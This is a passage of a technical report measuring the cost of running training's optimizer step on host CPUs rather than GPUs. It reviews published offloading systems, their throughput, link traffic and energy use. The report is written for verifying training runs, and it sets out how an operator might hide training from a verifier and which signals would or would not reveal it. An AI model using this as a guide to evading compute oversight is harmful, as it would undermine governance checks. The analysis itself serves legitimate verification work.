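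Two obstacles prevent the remaining overlap. First, training software usually checks all the gradients together before it changes any weight, both to catch invalid numbers and to scale down unusually large gradients, so the CPU must wait for the last gradient before it starts. Second, the backward pass finishes with the first layer, which the next forward pass needs first.

Ren and colleagues solve this by letting the weights lag by one step. While the CPU applies one step's gradients, the GPU runs the next step's passes with slightly outdated weights. The time per step becomes the longer of the GPU's work and the CPU's work, including transfers. In the example, the CPU's 1.45 seconds would no longer add to the step time, because the passes take 12 seconds. The lag changes the training procedure, but Ren and colleagues found no loss of final accuracy in two tests that introduced it after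 40 steps.

Other designs avoid outdated weights. *GreedySnake* (2025) postpones part of the update into the next forward pass but completes each layer's share just before the GPU reaches that layer. In SuperOffload, the CPU begins updating before the checks are finished, and it reverses the update if they fail. Lian and colleagues give the resulting time per step as:

T = forward pass + backward pass + CPU update of one bucket

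In Lian et al.'s design, the system transfers parameters or gradients in 64 MB groups called buckets. At 500 GB per second, the CPU would need one or two milliseconds to update a bucket, compared with 450 milliseconds for the whole model. Lian et al. point out that offloaded training could in theory be faster than ordinary training, because the GPU no longer spends time on most of the update.

SuperOffload still runs part of the optimizer step on the GPU. To avoid waiting for the last few buckets, it keeps their optimizer state on the GPU and updates them there. *Deep Optimizer States* goes further and moves some of the state back to the GPU during the update phase, so that both processors work at once. In one illustration, the GPU updates one group of parameters for every two that the CPU updates. An operator who wanted no trace of the update on the accelerator would have to give up these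 speedups, which matter most when steps are short.

Below the break-even point, the CPU's work takes longer than the GPU's, so the accelerator has to wait for new weights under any schedule, even one that overlaps the two.

### What stays on the accelerator

In the example, the accelerator still does all but about 1/50,000 of the arithmetic. The backward pass, which inference lacks, takes about 8 of the 12 seconds.

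The gradients and new weights must still cross the link. Each update moves 16 GB in each direction. At about 12.5 seconds per step, that averages about 1.3 GB per second each way, or roughly 110 TB a day, which is only 4 percent of what a 32 GB per second link can carry. With a million tokens per step, the average falls to about 0.13 GB per second because the same 16 GB moves less often. The traffic's value as evidence would depend on whether the verifier could measure it independently of the operator, and on how much data the declared work normally moves across the same link.

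## Measured cost on servers that link CPU and GPU by PCIe

In the worked example, offloading over PCIe added about 12 percent to a step of 100,000 tokens and 1 percent to a step of a million. Published measurements range from a loss of a few percent to a fourteenfold slowdown, partly because they use different baselines. Engineers developed offloading for people who lack accelerator memory, so they usually compare it with a GPU that cannot hold the model or with an older offloading system. An operator hiding a training run in a large data center would have plenty of memory, so the relevant measure is the throughput lost compared with running the whole job, including the optimizer step, on the same accelerators. Few papers report this.

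### ZeRO-Offload on V100s

Ren and colleagues tested ZeRO-Offload on servers with 16 NVIDIA V100 GPUs of 32 GB each, two Intel processors and 1.5 TB of host memory. In their best-known result, a single V100 trained a 10-billion-parameter model at 40 TFLOPS. Without offloading, PyTorch, the standard training software, reached 30 TFLOPS on a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the largest that fitted. This shows that offloading makes larger models trainable, but it does not measure the cost of offloading, because the two models differ in size and larger layers usually make better use of a GPU.

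The large batch also meant that the update had almost no effect on the result. Ren and colleagues used 512 sequences per step, which the GPU processed ten at a time. If each sequence had about a thousand tokens, as is usual for this type of model, the forward and backward passes would have taken about 13 minutes at 40 TFLOPS. The update took 2.57 seconds on the CPU, compared with 1.00 second for PyTorch's version of Adam on the GPU, so the slower update would have added about 0.2 percent to the step. The CPU update was this fast only because the software was carefully written, since PyTorch's own CPU version of Adam took 14.76 seconds.

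Ren and colleagues also compared ZeRO-Offload with L2L, a system that keeps the model and optimizer state in host memory and moves them to the GPU one layer at a time for the forward and backward passes and the update. L2L performed the update faster but moved seven times as much data across the link. ZeRO-Offload had 14 percent higher throughput on average.

The most relevant comparison is with ZeRO-2, which divides the gradients and optimizer state among the GPUs and runs the update there. Ren and colleagues trained the 10-billion-parameter model with both systems on up to 128 GPUs. On 16 or fewer, ZeRO-2 ran out of memory because every GPU had to hold all 20 GB of the 16-bit weights as well as its share of everything else. On 32 GPUs ZeRO-2 could run, but ZeRO-Offload was slightly faster because it left room for larger batches. On 64 and 128 GPUs, each GPU's share of the state was small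 enough for ZeRO-2 to use similar batches, and it overtook ZeRO-Offload because it did not have to send data to the CPU and back. Ren and colleagues plot this gap without discussing its size, but ZeRO-Offload still ran at more than 30 TFLOPS per GPU, so the slowdown was evidently not prohibitive.

### The one-step delay

Ren and colleagues designed the delayed update for small batches. It lets the weights lag by one step. Training runs normally for the first few dozen steps, when gradients change quickly. The software then leaves the weights unchanged for one step, which starts the lag.

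With a batch of eight sequences, the delay raised throughput by a factor of 1.12 to 1.59, depending on the size of the model. A factor of 1.59 implies that the GPU had been waiting for about 37 percent of each step, and a factor of 1.12 implies about 11 percent. These figures are a better estimate of the slowdown from running the optimizer step outside the GPU than the 40 TFLOPS result is, because each comparison uses the same GPU and model.

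Ren and colleagues tested whether late updates harm learning by training models with and without the delay. They trained GPT-2 for 100,000 steps, with the delay starting after step 40. Its loss, a measure of the model's error, fell slightly more slowly than in the ordinary run between about steps 2,000 and 5,000, then matched it for the rest of training. They also fine-tuned BERT-large, a 336-million-parameter language model, to answer questions about passages of text. It reached the same accuracy score, 92.8, with and without the delay. Both models are small by current standards, so these tests don't show whether much larger models tolerate the delay as well.

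The delay did not become a standard feature of DeepSpeed, the free Microsoft library that includes ZeRO-Offload. Maurya, Rafique and colleagues (2025) write in *MLP-Offload* that DeepSpeed's developers removed the delay because it made models inconsistent, but according to a GitHub discussion opened by the user simey1128, they never added it to the main version. According to a reply there, the lag slightly changes the loss at each step, so the code fails DeepSpeed's tests that a speed improvement leaves training results unchanged. Failing such a test does not mean that the model learns less, but it does mean that an operator using the standard release could not simply turn the delay on.

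### Bringing part of the update back to the GPU

*Deep Optimizer States* (Maurya et al.) measured how fast GPUs and CPUs update parameters. The main test server had four H100s, two 48-core Intel processors and PCIe links that carried about 55 GB per second in each direction. Its four GPUs together updated about 100 billion parameters per second, and its CPUs about 8 billion. On an older server with V100s, the GPU updated 35 billion per second and the CPU 2 billion. At 28 bytes per parameter, the newer server's CPU rate requires about 220 GB per second of memory traffic, less than half the rate in the worked example. Adding CPU cores sped up the updates only up to a point, because the cores and the transfers compete for the same host memory.

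Maurya and colleagues' system splits the update between the CPU and GPU, using GPU memory that the activations no longer need. They calculated from the speeds of the processors and the link that the GPU should update half of the parameters, and trials on both servers confirmed this.

Maurya and colleagues tested models of 7 to 20 billion parameters on the H100 server, with one sequence of 2,048 tokens per GPU, or 8,192 tokens per step. Steps were 2 to 2.5 times as fast as with DeepSpeed's ordinary offloading. The speedup shrank with larger batches but was still at least 1.6 times at eight sequences per GPU, the most that fit. They acknowledge that even this design cannot match running the whole update on the GPU.

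Only part of the speedup came from returning work to the GPU. For the 20-billion-parameter model, better transfers during the backward pass gave a 1.9-fold speedup, and changes to the update phase raised the total to 2.5-fold. An operator who adopted the better transfers but kept the whole update on the CPU would have lost about a quarter of the faster design's throughput, though the batch size used exaggerates this loss.

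This matters for a verifier because the faster design leaves half of the optimizer step on the accelerator and raises the chip's reported utilization. For the 20-billion-parameter model, NVIDIA's monitoring software reported the GPU as 8 percent busy during the update phase when the CPU did all the updates, and close to 100 percent busy when the GPU did half of them, although the software also counts data transfers as activity.

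*ZenFlow* (Lan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) divides the work by the importance of the gradients instead. The paper reports that the largest 1 percent of gradients accounted for about 90 percent of the total by a standard measure of size. The GPU applies the most important gradients at every step, while the CPU accumulates the rest over several steps before applying them. The system ran 3.6 to 5 times as fast as existing offloading systems, without loss of accuracy in the paper's fine-tuning tests, and is now part of DeepSpeed. The accelerator also still performs an optimizer step in this design, though a much smaller one.

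### When the state spills onto disks

A single server may not have enough host memory for a large model's optimizer state. At 12 bytes per parameter, a 40-billion-parameter model needs 480 GB, nearly all of the 512 GB in the servers that Maurya and colleagues used for *MLP-Offload*. DeepSpeed needs much of that memory for other purposes, so it moves the state to the server's fast NVMe solid-state drives.

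The drives are far slower than memory. On four H100s, a step for the 40-billion-parameter model took 242 seconds, including 213 for the update. Whenever the state was on disk, reading and writing it took 99 percent of the update time. MLP-Offload spreads the state over the server's own drives and a shared file system. It also reverses the update order at every step, so that it starts with the portions still in memory from the previous step. These and other changes made training about 2.5 times as fast as with DeepSpeed's disk offloading.

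Maurya and colleagues also compare disk offloading with training without it. A 70-billion-parameter model took 24 seconds per step on about 80 A100s with 40 GB each. With disk offloading on a tenth as many GPUs, DeepSpeed took 168 seconds and MLP-Offload took about 115. The offloaded runs therefore used less GPU time per step, about 1,340 GPU-seconds for DeepSpeed and 920 for MLP-Offload, compared with 1,900 for the large cluster. However, the 80-GPU figure seems to come from earlier work by the same team, and the runs may not have processed the same number of tokens. The comparison also favors offloading for using fewer GPUs, which doesn't benefit an operator who already has them.

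Disk speed matters little for frontier training because the optimizer state fits in server memory. A model with a trillion parameters would have about 12 TB of optimizer state, which a few dozen servers with 512 GB of memory each could hold. A run on tens of thousands of accelerators would have thousands of servers. Disk speed would matter mainly for a covert run on a handful of machines.

### Hybrid and single-GPU systems from 2026

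*Fast and Memory Efficient Offload Training Framework with Hybrid XPU Computation* describes MemFerry, which keeps the optimizer update on the CPU and speeds up the transfers around it. The GPU reads some layers' weights directly from host memory while it copies other layers into its own memory. On V100s and A100s with older PCIe 3.0 links, MemFerry was up to 1.68 times as fast as ZeRO-Offload. The gain was largest for small models such as BERT-base and fell to 7 to 32 percent for larger ones, because computation already took up more of each step.

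All of those speedups are relative to other offloading systems. The paper includes one comparison with ordinary training, for GPT-2. The GPU was busy 63 percent of the time with ZeRO-Offload and more than 80 percent of the time without offloading. This gap suggests that offloading reduces throughput by a fifth or more, though utilisation is only a rough guide.

*An Efficient Heterogeneous Co-Design for Fine-Tuning on a Single GPU* (Yang and Wen, 2026) reports a much smaller loss with every update on the CPU. In its system, SlideFormer, the CPU updates each layer as soon as that layer's gradients arrive, while the GPU continues the backward pass through the remaining layers. The update adds almost no time if sending a layer's gradients to the CPU and updating the layer takes less time than the GPU spends on one layer.

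Yang and Wen timed this for a 14-billion-parameter model with sequences of 1,024 tokens. They used a desktop computer with an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, and a server with an A100:

| GPU | Tokens per batch | Backward pass, one layer | Transfer and CPU update, one layer | GPU utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 16,384 | 170 ms | 197 ms | 93.1% |
| RTX 4090 | 32,768 | 340 ms | 220 ms | 96.9% |
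| RTX 4090 | 65,536 | 660 ms | 220 ms | 98.4% |
| A100 | 32,768 | 225 ms | 176 ms | 97.2% |
| A100 | 65,536 | 450 ms | 176 ms | 98.8% |
| A100 | 131,072 | 910 ms | 178 ms | 99.3% |

As expected from the arithmetic, only the GPU's time grows with the number of tokens. On the A100, the GPU and CPU times would be equal at about 25,000 tokens. A faster GPU paired with the same CPU would need more tokens to reach that point.

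Across a range of model sizes on the RTX 4090, SlideFormer reached 90 to 95 percent of the GPU's peak speed for fine-tuning without offloading. On the A100 it exceeded 95 percent. Most of these models could not have fitted on the RTX 4090 without offloading, so the peak speed was presumably measured on a smaller model. The CPU updates some layers before the GPU has computed the gradients for others, so the software cannot do the usual check of all the gradients before updating any layer. Yang and Wen tested speed and memory use but did not test whether this affected what the models learned.

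*TRANSIT* (Kim, Satchanov and colleagues, 2026) used larger clusters of up to 64 H100s. Its baseline was the smallest number of GPUs that could hold all the training state in their own memory. Training Llama 3 70B on 16 GPUs instead of 24, using existing methods of drawing on host memory, reduced throughput per GPU by up to about 38 percent. That figure covers both offloading by the training software and automatic paging by the GPU's driver, so it does not isolate the effect of CPU updates.

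Kim and colleagues' own system, TRANSIT, kept more than 90 percent of the baseline's throughput per GPU while using up to half as many GPUs. In some configurations throughput per GPU rose, because using fewer GPUs reduced communication. But TRANSIT uses the CPU's memory and not its cores. The GPU reads what it needs over PCIe and still runs the update, so these results do not show how much moving the update off the accelerator would slow training.

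### Comparisons with ample accelerator memory

*OOM* (2026), which covers the training of mixture-of-experts models on H100 and RTX 4090 servers, also uses baselines that nearly all offload, including a version of NVIDIA's Megatron-LM with the optimizer on the CPU. These baselines suit readers who need to fit a model into limited memory, but a system can be twice as fast as other offloading systems and still be much slower than ordinary training.

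Two papers each compare step times with and without CPU updates, keeping the model and kind of server the same. Lan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on four A100s. A step took 0.5 seconds without offloading and 7 seconds with ZeRO-Offload, a fourteenfold slowdown. The CPU update took 4.6 seconds, even with 128 threads, and returning the weights took another 0.5. The backward pass took 2 seconds, four times as long as a whole step without offloading, presumably because it had to wait for gradients to cross the link. In *MLP-Offload*, Maurya and colleagues report 0.4 seconds per step for a 20-billion-parameter model held entirely in GPU memory, 3.7 seconds with the state in host memory and 67 seconds with it on disk.

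Such ratios are a poor guide to large training runs because the steps were so short. The added time is more useful. It was 6.5 seconds in the first case and 3.3 seconds in the second, when the state was in host memory. If *MLP-Offload* used its usual 8,192 tokens per step here, each H100 would have had to sustain about 600 TFLOPS to finish in 0.4 seconds. That is implausibly fast for such a small batch, so the step may have used even fewer tokens. The 3.3-second figure is more plausible, since the CPU update alone would take 2.5 seconds at 8 billion parameters per second.

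The added time should change little with the number of tokens, provided the software accumulates gradients on the GPU and sends them once per update. With a million tokens per step and 400 TFLOPS per GPU, the passes for the 20-billion-parameter model would take about 75 seconds on four H100s, and another 3.3 seconds would add about 4 percent. On Lan and colleagues' server, at 150 TFLOPS per A100, the passes would take about 70 seconds and the increase would be about 9 percent. Both percentages are extrapolations. They are well above the 1 percent in the worked example, mainly because these servers updated parameters more slowly than the example assumed.

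*LACCO* (2026) reports throughput for a 0.5-billion-parameter model on A100s with about half their memory in use. It was 147,800 tokens per second with some optimizer state in host memory and 148,200 with all of it on the GPUs, a difference of 0.3 percent. The method keeps two sets of optimizer state and stores the inactive one in host memory. The CPU apparently updates nothing, so the comparison measures only the effect of storing state on the host, not of running the optimizer step there.

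None of these papers measures the case that matters most for verification, which is a run on hundreds or thousands of current accelerators with a million or more tokens per step. Measuring it would require timing the run with the whole update on host CPUs and again with it on the accelerators. Ren and colleagues' test on 128 V100s comes closest in scale, but GPUs have since become much faster relative to the CPUs beside them. The available evidence suggests that running the update on host CPUs over PCIe would slow training by a few percent to about 10 percent at large batch sizes, and could slow fine-tuning severalfold at a few thousand tokens per step.

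## Measured cost on chips that package CPU and GPU together

A superchip such as NVIDIA's GH200 moves data between CPU and GPU much faster than older servers do, but its GPU is also much faster relative to its CPU. The link inside a GH200 carries 900 GB per second, counting both directions. Lian and colleagues give 32 GB per second for the PCIe link in an older V100 server and 64 GB per second for an A100 server. One GPU can do 60 times as many operations per second as the CPU in the V100 server, 136 times as many in the A100 server, and 330 times as many in the GH200. Memory bandwidth limits the Adam update, and the GH200's CPU has three to five times as much of it as the CPUs in the older servers, so the larger gap in operations per second matters less.

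### Older software on the new chip

When Lian and colleagues first ran ZeRO-Offload on the GH200, without adapting it, the GPU was idle for 40 to 50 percent of each step. They used the largest model that ZeRO-Offload could hold and the largest batch that fit alongside it, so little memory was left for activations and the steps were probably short. Most of the idle time came from the wait described earlier, which occurs because the CPU cannot start its update until it has every gradient.

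Other offloading software did even worse. The offloading mode of FSDP, PyTorch's system for dividing a model among GPUs, stayed below 15 TFLOPS because it used PyTorch's slow CPU version of Adam. ZeRO-Infinity, a successor to ZeRO-Offload, stayed below 50 TFLOPS. It moved data in small pieces, which can reduce the link's speed to 50 GB per second.

Converting between number formats was another bottleneck. ZeRO-Offload sends 16-bit numbers to limit traffic and has the CPU convert them to 32 bits. On a GH200, this takes about twice as long as converting on the GPU and sending 32-bit numbers. SuperOffload therefore converts on the GPU and moves 8 bytes per parameter at each step, double the minimum that Ren and colleagues derived for ZeRO-Offload. For the 8-billion-parameter model in the worked example, that is 32 GB each way, which takes about 0.07 seconds. The change also doubles the traffic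 that a verifier watching the link could measure.

### Updating before the checks are finished

SuperOffload's largest gain comes from letting the CPU start the optimizer step before the usual checks for invalid or unusually large gradients have finished. The CPU updates each group of parameters as soon as the gradients for that group arrive. A background process runs the checks while the GPU computes the next forward pass, and the GPU reads the result at the end of that pass. If the gradients contained invalid values, the system discards the update, and if they were too large, it reverses the update and repeats it with scaled-down gradients. The weights end up the same as in ordinary training, unlike with ZeRO-Offload's delayed update.

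This helps only if the checks rarely fail. Lian and colleagues tested it with a 175-billion-parameter model on 16 superchips for 80,000 steps. Reversals were frequent in the first 1,000 steps, while training was unstable. Between steps 1,000 and 80,000 there were 93 reversals, about one every 850 steps. Each took about 2 seconds, or less than 200 seconds in total. Two seconds per reversal is plausible, since each CPU held about 11 billion parameters and would have needed about 0.8 seconds to undo an update and about the same to redo it.

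The paper calls the model GPT-style, but in a post about the software's release, Lian and colleagues identify it as BLOOM-176B, an open language model of almost the same size. The rate could differ in other runs because it depends on how low the developers set the limit on gradient size.

### What each change contributed

To separate the effects, Lian and colleagues switched on SuperOffload's components one at a time while training a 5-billion-parameter model on one GH200:

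| Components in use | Throughput (TFLOPS) | Gain from the last one added |
|---|---|---|
| None | 116.2 | |
| Adam rewritten for the GH200's CPU | 128.2 | 10% |
| Number conversion on the GPU | 144.5 | 13% |
| Updates before the checks finish | 209.4 | 45% |
| Last groups of parameters updated on the GPU | 238.9 | 14% |

The final component keeps part of the optimizer step on the GPU so that SuperOffload doesn't have to wait for the last groups. SuperOffload finds the best number of groups to keep there by trial, for each model and batch size. Removing this component, which moves the entire update off the GPU, reduced throughput from 239 to 209 TFLOPS in this test, or about 12 percent.

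The percentage loss would be much smaller for a longer step. If each of the batch's eight sequences had 1,024 tokens, a step took about 1.03 seconds with the final component and 1.17 without it, a difference of about 0.15 seconds. The same delay would reduce throughput by about 1 percent in a step of 100,000 tokens.

Even 0.15 seconds is more than the design should lose. By Lian and colleagues' formula, the GPU should wait only the one or two milliseconds that the CPU takes to update a single group. The measured loss suggests that the CPU was further behind than they assumed. Some of the gain may also have come from a change in group size, which is part of the same component.

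### The CPU update compared with the estimate

The estimate in the worked example was 0.45 seconds for the CPU to update 8 billion parameters. Lian and colleagues measured 0.608 seconds with their own version of Adam, 0.769 seconds with ZeRO-Offload's and 1.834 seconds with PyTorch's. At 28 bytes per parameter, the fastest version moved about 370 GB per second, 74 percent of the 500 GB per second assumed in the estimate.

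The assumption about bandwidth may have been wrong. *MegaTrain* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives a bandwidth of 384 to 512 GB per second for the CPU memory of the 480 GB GH200, the version Lian and colleagues used for their single-chip tests. At 384 GB per second, the hardware would need at least 0.58 seconds to move the data, which is close to the measured time. The measured times also grow almost in proportion to the number of parameters, from 0.082 seconds for 1 billion, as they should if memory bandwidth limits the update.

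If nothing overlaps, the measured time raises the extra time on a superchip in the worked example from about 4 percent to about 6 percent. It also raises the batch size at which the CPU update takes as long as the forward and backward passes, from about 3,700 tokens to about 5,000.

The measurement also shows that having a CPU for every GPU matters more than the fast link. The GH200's CPU updates about 13 billion parameters per second for a single GPU. In the H100 server that Maurya and colleagues tested, two Intel processors updated about 8 billion per second for four GPUs, or 2 billion for each. At that rate, the worked example's update would take about 4 seconds, while sending the gradients over PCIe would take half a second.

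### Why offloading beat training on the GPU alone

On one GH200 with a batch of eight sequences, SuperOffload averaged twice the throughput of ZeRO-Offload, with a maximum of 2.5 times. It was also faster than ordinary PyTorch training without offloading, by up to 67 percent, at every model size that both could train. Ordinary training ran out of memory above 3.5 billion parameters.

Lian and colleagues give two reasons. The GPU no longer spends time on most of the update, and moving the optimizer state out of GPU memory leaves more room for activations. When a batch did not fit, they split it into smaller pieces or recomputed the activations during the backward pass, and reported whichever was faster. Smaller pieces use the GPU less efficiently, and recomputation adds about a third more arithmetic, which the reported TFLOPS figures don't include.

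By a rough calculation, nearly all of the gain comes from freeing GPU memory. The GPU's memory bandwidth is 4,000 GB per second, so updating 3.5 billion parameters there takes only about 0.025 seconds. At 200 TFLOPS, the forward and backward passes for eight sequences of 1,024 tokens would take about 0.86 seconds. Moving the whole update off the GPU would therefore save about 3 percent, compared with about 25 percent for avoiding recomputation.

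An operator with plenty of accelerators would not see most of this gain, because there is no recomputation to avoid once a model and its activations fit comfortably in GPU memory.

### From 16 chips to a large cluster

Lian and colleagues also compared SuperOffload with systems that divide a model among several GPUs without offloading. They trained models of 5 to 20 billion parameters on 4 and 16 superchips. SuperOffload's throughput was up to 83 percent higher than that of NVIDIA's Megatron training software, up to 46 percent higher than ZeRO-2's, and up to 37 percent higher than ZeRO-3's. ZeRO-3 divides the weights among the GPUs as well as the gradients and optimizer state.

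These figures are maxima, and GPU memory was still scarce in some of the tests. With 15 billion parameters on four GPUs, the weights, gradients and optimizer state take 240 GB of the 384 GB available, not counting activations. Megatron and ZeRO-3 both ran out of memory at that size. For a 20-billion-parameter model on 16 GPUs, the weights, gradients and optimizer state take 20 GB per GPU, about a fifth of each GPU's memory, so there is less to gain from moving them off the GPU.

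The advantage should shrink further as clusters grow. Divided evenly among 10,000 GPUs, the optimizer state of a trillion-parameter model takes up only 1.2 GB on each, so moving it elsewhere would make little difference to the batch size. Offloading would also take less time, because each CPU would update only 100 million parameters, which takes about 8 milliseconds at the speed measured on the GH200. If the cluster processed four million tokens per step at 400 TFLOPS per GPU, the forward and backward passes would take about 6 seconds. Moving the update to the CPUs would therefore have little effect on throughput.

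This extrapolates from tests on 16 chips and assumes that the software keeps thousands of CPUs synchronized. All the GPUs wait for the slowest processor, so one busy or badly configured CPU could delay the whole cluster. Even within a single server, Lian and colleagues had to tie each process to the CPU packaged with its GPU, because otherwise the data could travel through a much slower connection between superchips.

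### Keeping the whole update on the CPU

MegaTrain (Yuan et al.) runs the entire optimizer step on the CPU. It also moves more than SuperOffload does, keeping the weights in CPU memory and sending them to the GPU one layer at a time. The GPU discards each layer after using it, so it fetches each one three times: for the forward pass, to recompute activations, and for the backward pass, when it also sends the gradients out.

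On one GH200, Yuan and colleagues measured MegaTrain at 284 TFLOPS for a 7-billion-parameter model and 264 TFLOPS for a 14-billion-parameter model. The 14-billion result was 1.84 times the throughput of ZeRO-3 with CPU offloading. At 32 billion parameters, MegaTrain still ran above 250 TFLOPS, while the other offloading systems ran out of memory.

The batches were large. In one test with the smallest of these models, a step covered about 163,000 tokens and took 27 seconds. If MegaTrain's CPU code is as fast as SuperOffload's, the update would take about 0.6 seconds, or 2 percent of the step, even if none of it overlapped with the GPU's work. Recomputation lowers the reported throughput more than the update does, because that figure leaves out the arithmetic recomputation requires.

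Unlike SuperOffload, MegaTrain does not outperform ordinary training. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that PyTorch without offloading has high throughput at 7 billion parameters and loses this advantage only when a model no longer fits in GPU memory. This agrees with the calculation above, in which offloading helps mainly by relieving a memory shortage.

MegaTrain also ran on an A100 with an ordinary PCIe link, where it reached 128 TFLOPS for the 7-billion-parameter model. That is 41 percent of the A100's peak, compared with 29 percent of the GH200's. Many things differ between the two machines, but the slower link evidently did not slow training much when each step had enough tokens. The fast link matters most for short steps, which have little computation to overlap with the transfers.

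Updating on the CPU did not make the models less accurate. After fine-tuning on about 276,500 mathematics problems, the 7-billion-parameter model answered 88.99 percent of the test problems correctly when trained with MegaTrain and 88.91 percent when trained with ordinary PyTorch. The 14-billion-parameter model scored 92.52 percent with MegaTrain and 92.41 percent with ZeRO-3 with offloading.

### Power and energy

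Offloading could in principle also raise an operator's electricity bill by moving more data. Ahmed, Abdulah and colleagues (2026) measured energy use on JUPITER, a German supercomputer with about 24,000 GH200s, in *Cross-Layer Energy Analysis of Multimodal Training on Grace Hopper Superchips*. They trained models with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters that take both video and text, and read the circuit boards' power sensors every tenth of a second.

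They compared training without offloading with two kinds of offloading. In the synchronous kind, the GPU waits while the CPU runs the update, as in ZeRO-Offload. The asynchronous kind is SuperOffload. The table compares training without offloading, given first in each cell, with asynchronous offloading:

| Model | GPUs | GPU power (W) | Throughput per GPU (TFLOPS) | Time (minutes) | Energy (kJ) |
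|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 4 | 490 → 495 | 428 → 449 | 20.8 → 18.9 | 3,020 → 2,810 |
| 32 billion | 16 | 456 → 479 | 478 → 512 | 19.6 → 16.8 | 10,972 → 10,224 |
| 72 billion | 32 | 406 → 448 | 465 → 495 | 27.6 → 21.8 | 27,943 → 24,314 |

The GPUs drew more power with offloading because they spent less time waiting, but the runs finished sooner and used less energy in total. The CPUs drew between 55 and 71 watts in all the optimizer tests, so the update added at most 16 watts per superchip on average. JUPITER limits each CPU to 100 watts by default to leave more power for the GPU.

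The energy savings are uncertain because Ahmed and colleagues state reductions of about 13, 13 and 10 percent, but the energy figures in the table give 7, 7 and 13 percent. The table's figures are probably more reliable, because dividing them by the running times gives 530 to 630 watts per superchip, which is plausible for hardware with a limit of about 680 watts. The same check shows that the figures cover whole runs, although the paper describes them as the energy of a single training step.

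The offloaded runs also used the memory that offloading had freed to process twice as many samples per GPU at a time, so the comparison combines the effects of offloading and a larger batch, as does Lian and colleagues' comparison with ordinary training. The amount of work may have differed too. Multiplying throughput by time gives 5 to 16 percent less computation for the offloaded runs, although the number of training samples was supposed to be constant.

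Energy per operation is a fairer measure because it accounts for differences in the amount of work. Ahmed and colleagues report that asynchronous offloading raised the computation done per kilojoule by 7.5 percent for the smallest model, lowered it by 4.8 percent for the middle one and raised it by 0.8 percent for the largest. With synchronous offloading, the changes were −6.4, +0.9 and +1.1 percent. There is no consistent trend with model size, and offloading appears to have little effect on the energy used for training on a GH200.

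Power during the step changed more noticeably. With asynchronous offloading, the 7-billion-parameter model's power draw was steadier in the backward pass and fell in the optimizer phase. It did not fall there without offloading or with synchronous offloading. These readings cover the whole board, including the CPU, so they do not show what a sensor on the GPU alone would record.

### GB200 and later chips

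In their post about the release, Lian and colleagues also recommend SuperOffload for NVIDIA's newer GB200 and AMD's MI300A, but they measured it only on the GH200. The MI300A is unusual in that its CPU and GPU cores share the same memory, so gradients would not have to cross a link between separate memories, and moving the update to the CPU would free no memory.

NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) gives results for the GB200, but for the kind of offloading described in *Miles v0.1*, in which the optimizer state returns to the GPU for the update. For DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 685 billion parameters, this freed 15 to 20 GB per GPU and added 0.1 to 0.2 seconds to each step. With this kind of offloading and many other optimizations, NVIDIA's benchmarks on 256 GPUs reached 1,048 TFLOPS per GPU on the GB200 and 1,233 on the newer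 GB300.

At the GB200's rate, the 256 GPUs together processed about a million tokens per second. A step of ten million tokens would take about 10 seconds, so the offloading would add 1 or 2 percent to the step time. NVIDIA rates the offloading's overhead as medium and recommends it only for runs short of GPU memory. An operator who followed this advice would save memory on some of the newest superchips, but the optimizer step would stay on the accelerator.

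The time needed to run the update itself on a GB200's CPU can only be estimated. Each GB200 has one CPU for two GPUs, so for DeepSeek-V3 on 256 GPUs, each CPU would update about 5.4 billion parameters. At the speed Lian and colleagues measured on the GH200, which has the same type of CPU, this would take about 0.4 seconds, or 4 percent of a ten-second step if none of it overlapped with other work. On a GB300, which would finish the same step in about 8 seconds, the update would take about 5 percent of the step. DeepSeek-V3 is a demanding case because each token uses only 37 billion of its 685 billion parameters.

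## Where optimizers already run on host CPUs

Developers openly run the optimizer step on host CPUs, usually because their accelerators are short of memory. DeepSpeed, PyTorch and NVIDIA's Megatron-Core all support this, but users have to turn it on. The method works best for fine-tuning on a few GPUs. In 2023, Huawei researchers described training a trillion-parameter model this way, but it is unclear whether developers of today's frontier models do the same.

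### Three practices with similar names

Engineers use the word "offloading" for at least three practices, and only one of them takes the update off the accelerator.

| Practice | What host memory holds | Where the update runs | What crosses the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host update | Optimizer state | CPU | Gradients out and new weights back, at each update |
| State offloading | Optimizer state, between updates | Accelerator | The whole state, out and back, at each update |
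| Activation offloading | Activations | Usually the accelerator | Activations, out in the forward pass and back in the backward pass |

Updating on the host avoids moving the whole optimizer state back and forth. Another reason to do it, according to Maurya and colleagues, is that the low-precision weights typically fill the GPU's memory and leave little room to bring the state back.

State offloading, as in *Miles v0.1* and Megatron-Core, accepts the extra traffic in order to use the GPU's speed.

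Activation offloading can also produce heavy traffic to the host, though it is unrelated to the optimizer. PyTorch's *Graph-based CPU Offloading for TorchTitan Frontier Model Training* (2026) describes a version released in June for PyTorch's large-scale training software. In tests on eight H100s, it moved up to 28.8 GB of activations for a 14-billion-parameter model. The model's 16-bit gradients would take up about the same space, so a verifier could not tell from traffic volume alone whether the host was running the optimizer step.

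The names are easy to confuse. DeepSpeed's `offload_optimizer` setting runs the update on the CPU, while its `offload_states` function only stores data there. Megatron-Core makes the same distinction between "optimizer CPU offload" and "optimizer state offloading". If an operator declares only "optimizer offloading", a verifier can't tell which chip changes the weights.

### Support in the main frameworks

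The documentation gives the following picture for 2026:

| Framework | Version or date | Can the CPU run the update? | Default | Can it store the state on the host but update on the GPU? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeed | November 2026 | Yes, all or part of it | Off | Yes, since September 2024 |
| PyTorch FSDP2 | 2.12, April 2026 | Yes, all of it | Off | Not among its offloading policies |
| Megatron-Core | 0.15.0 | Yes, any fraction | Off | Yes, described in March 2026 |

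According to DeepSpeed's documentation for ZeRO, the method that Rajbhandari and colleagues introduced, the optimizer update can run on the host CPU at all three of ZeRO's levels of dividing a model among GPUs. A comment in DeepSpeed's code confirms that the CPU runs the update even if the optimizer state is on a solid-state drive. At the highest level, users can also choose what share of the state goes to the CPU. DeepSpeed added the setting for storage alone later, in September 2024.

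FSDP2, the current version of PyTorch's FSDP, has a single offload policy for weights, gradients and optimizer state. It keeps all three in host memory and runs the optimizer step on the CPU, according to PyTorch's *torch.distributed.fsdp.fully_shard* (2024, last updated April 2026). FSDP2 copies the weights to the GPU whenever the forward or backward pass needs them, so more data crosses the link between CPU and GPU than with ZeRO-Offload.

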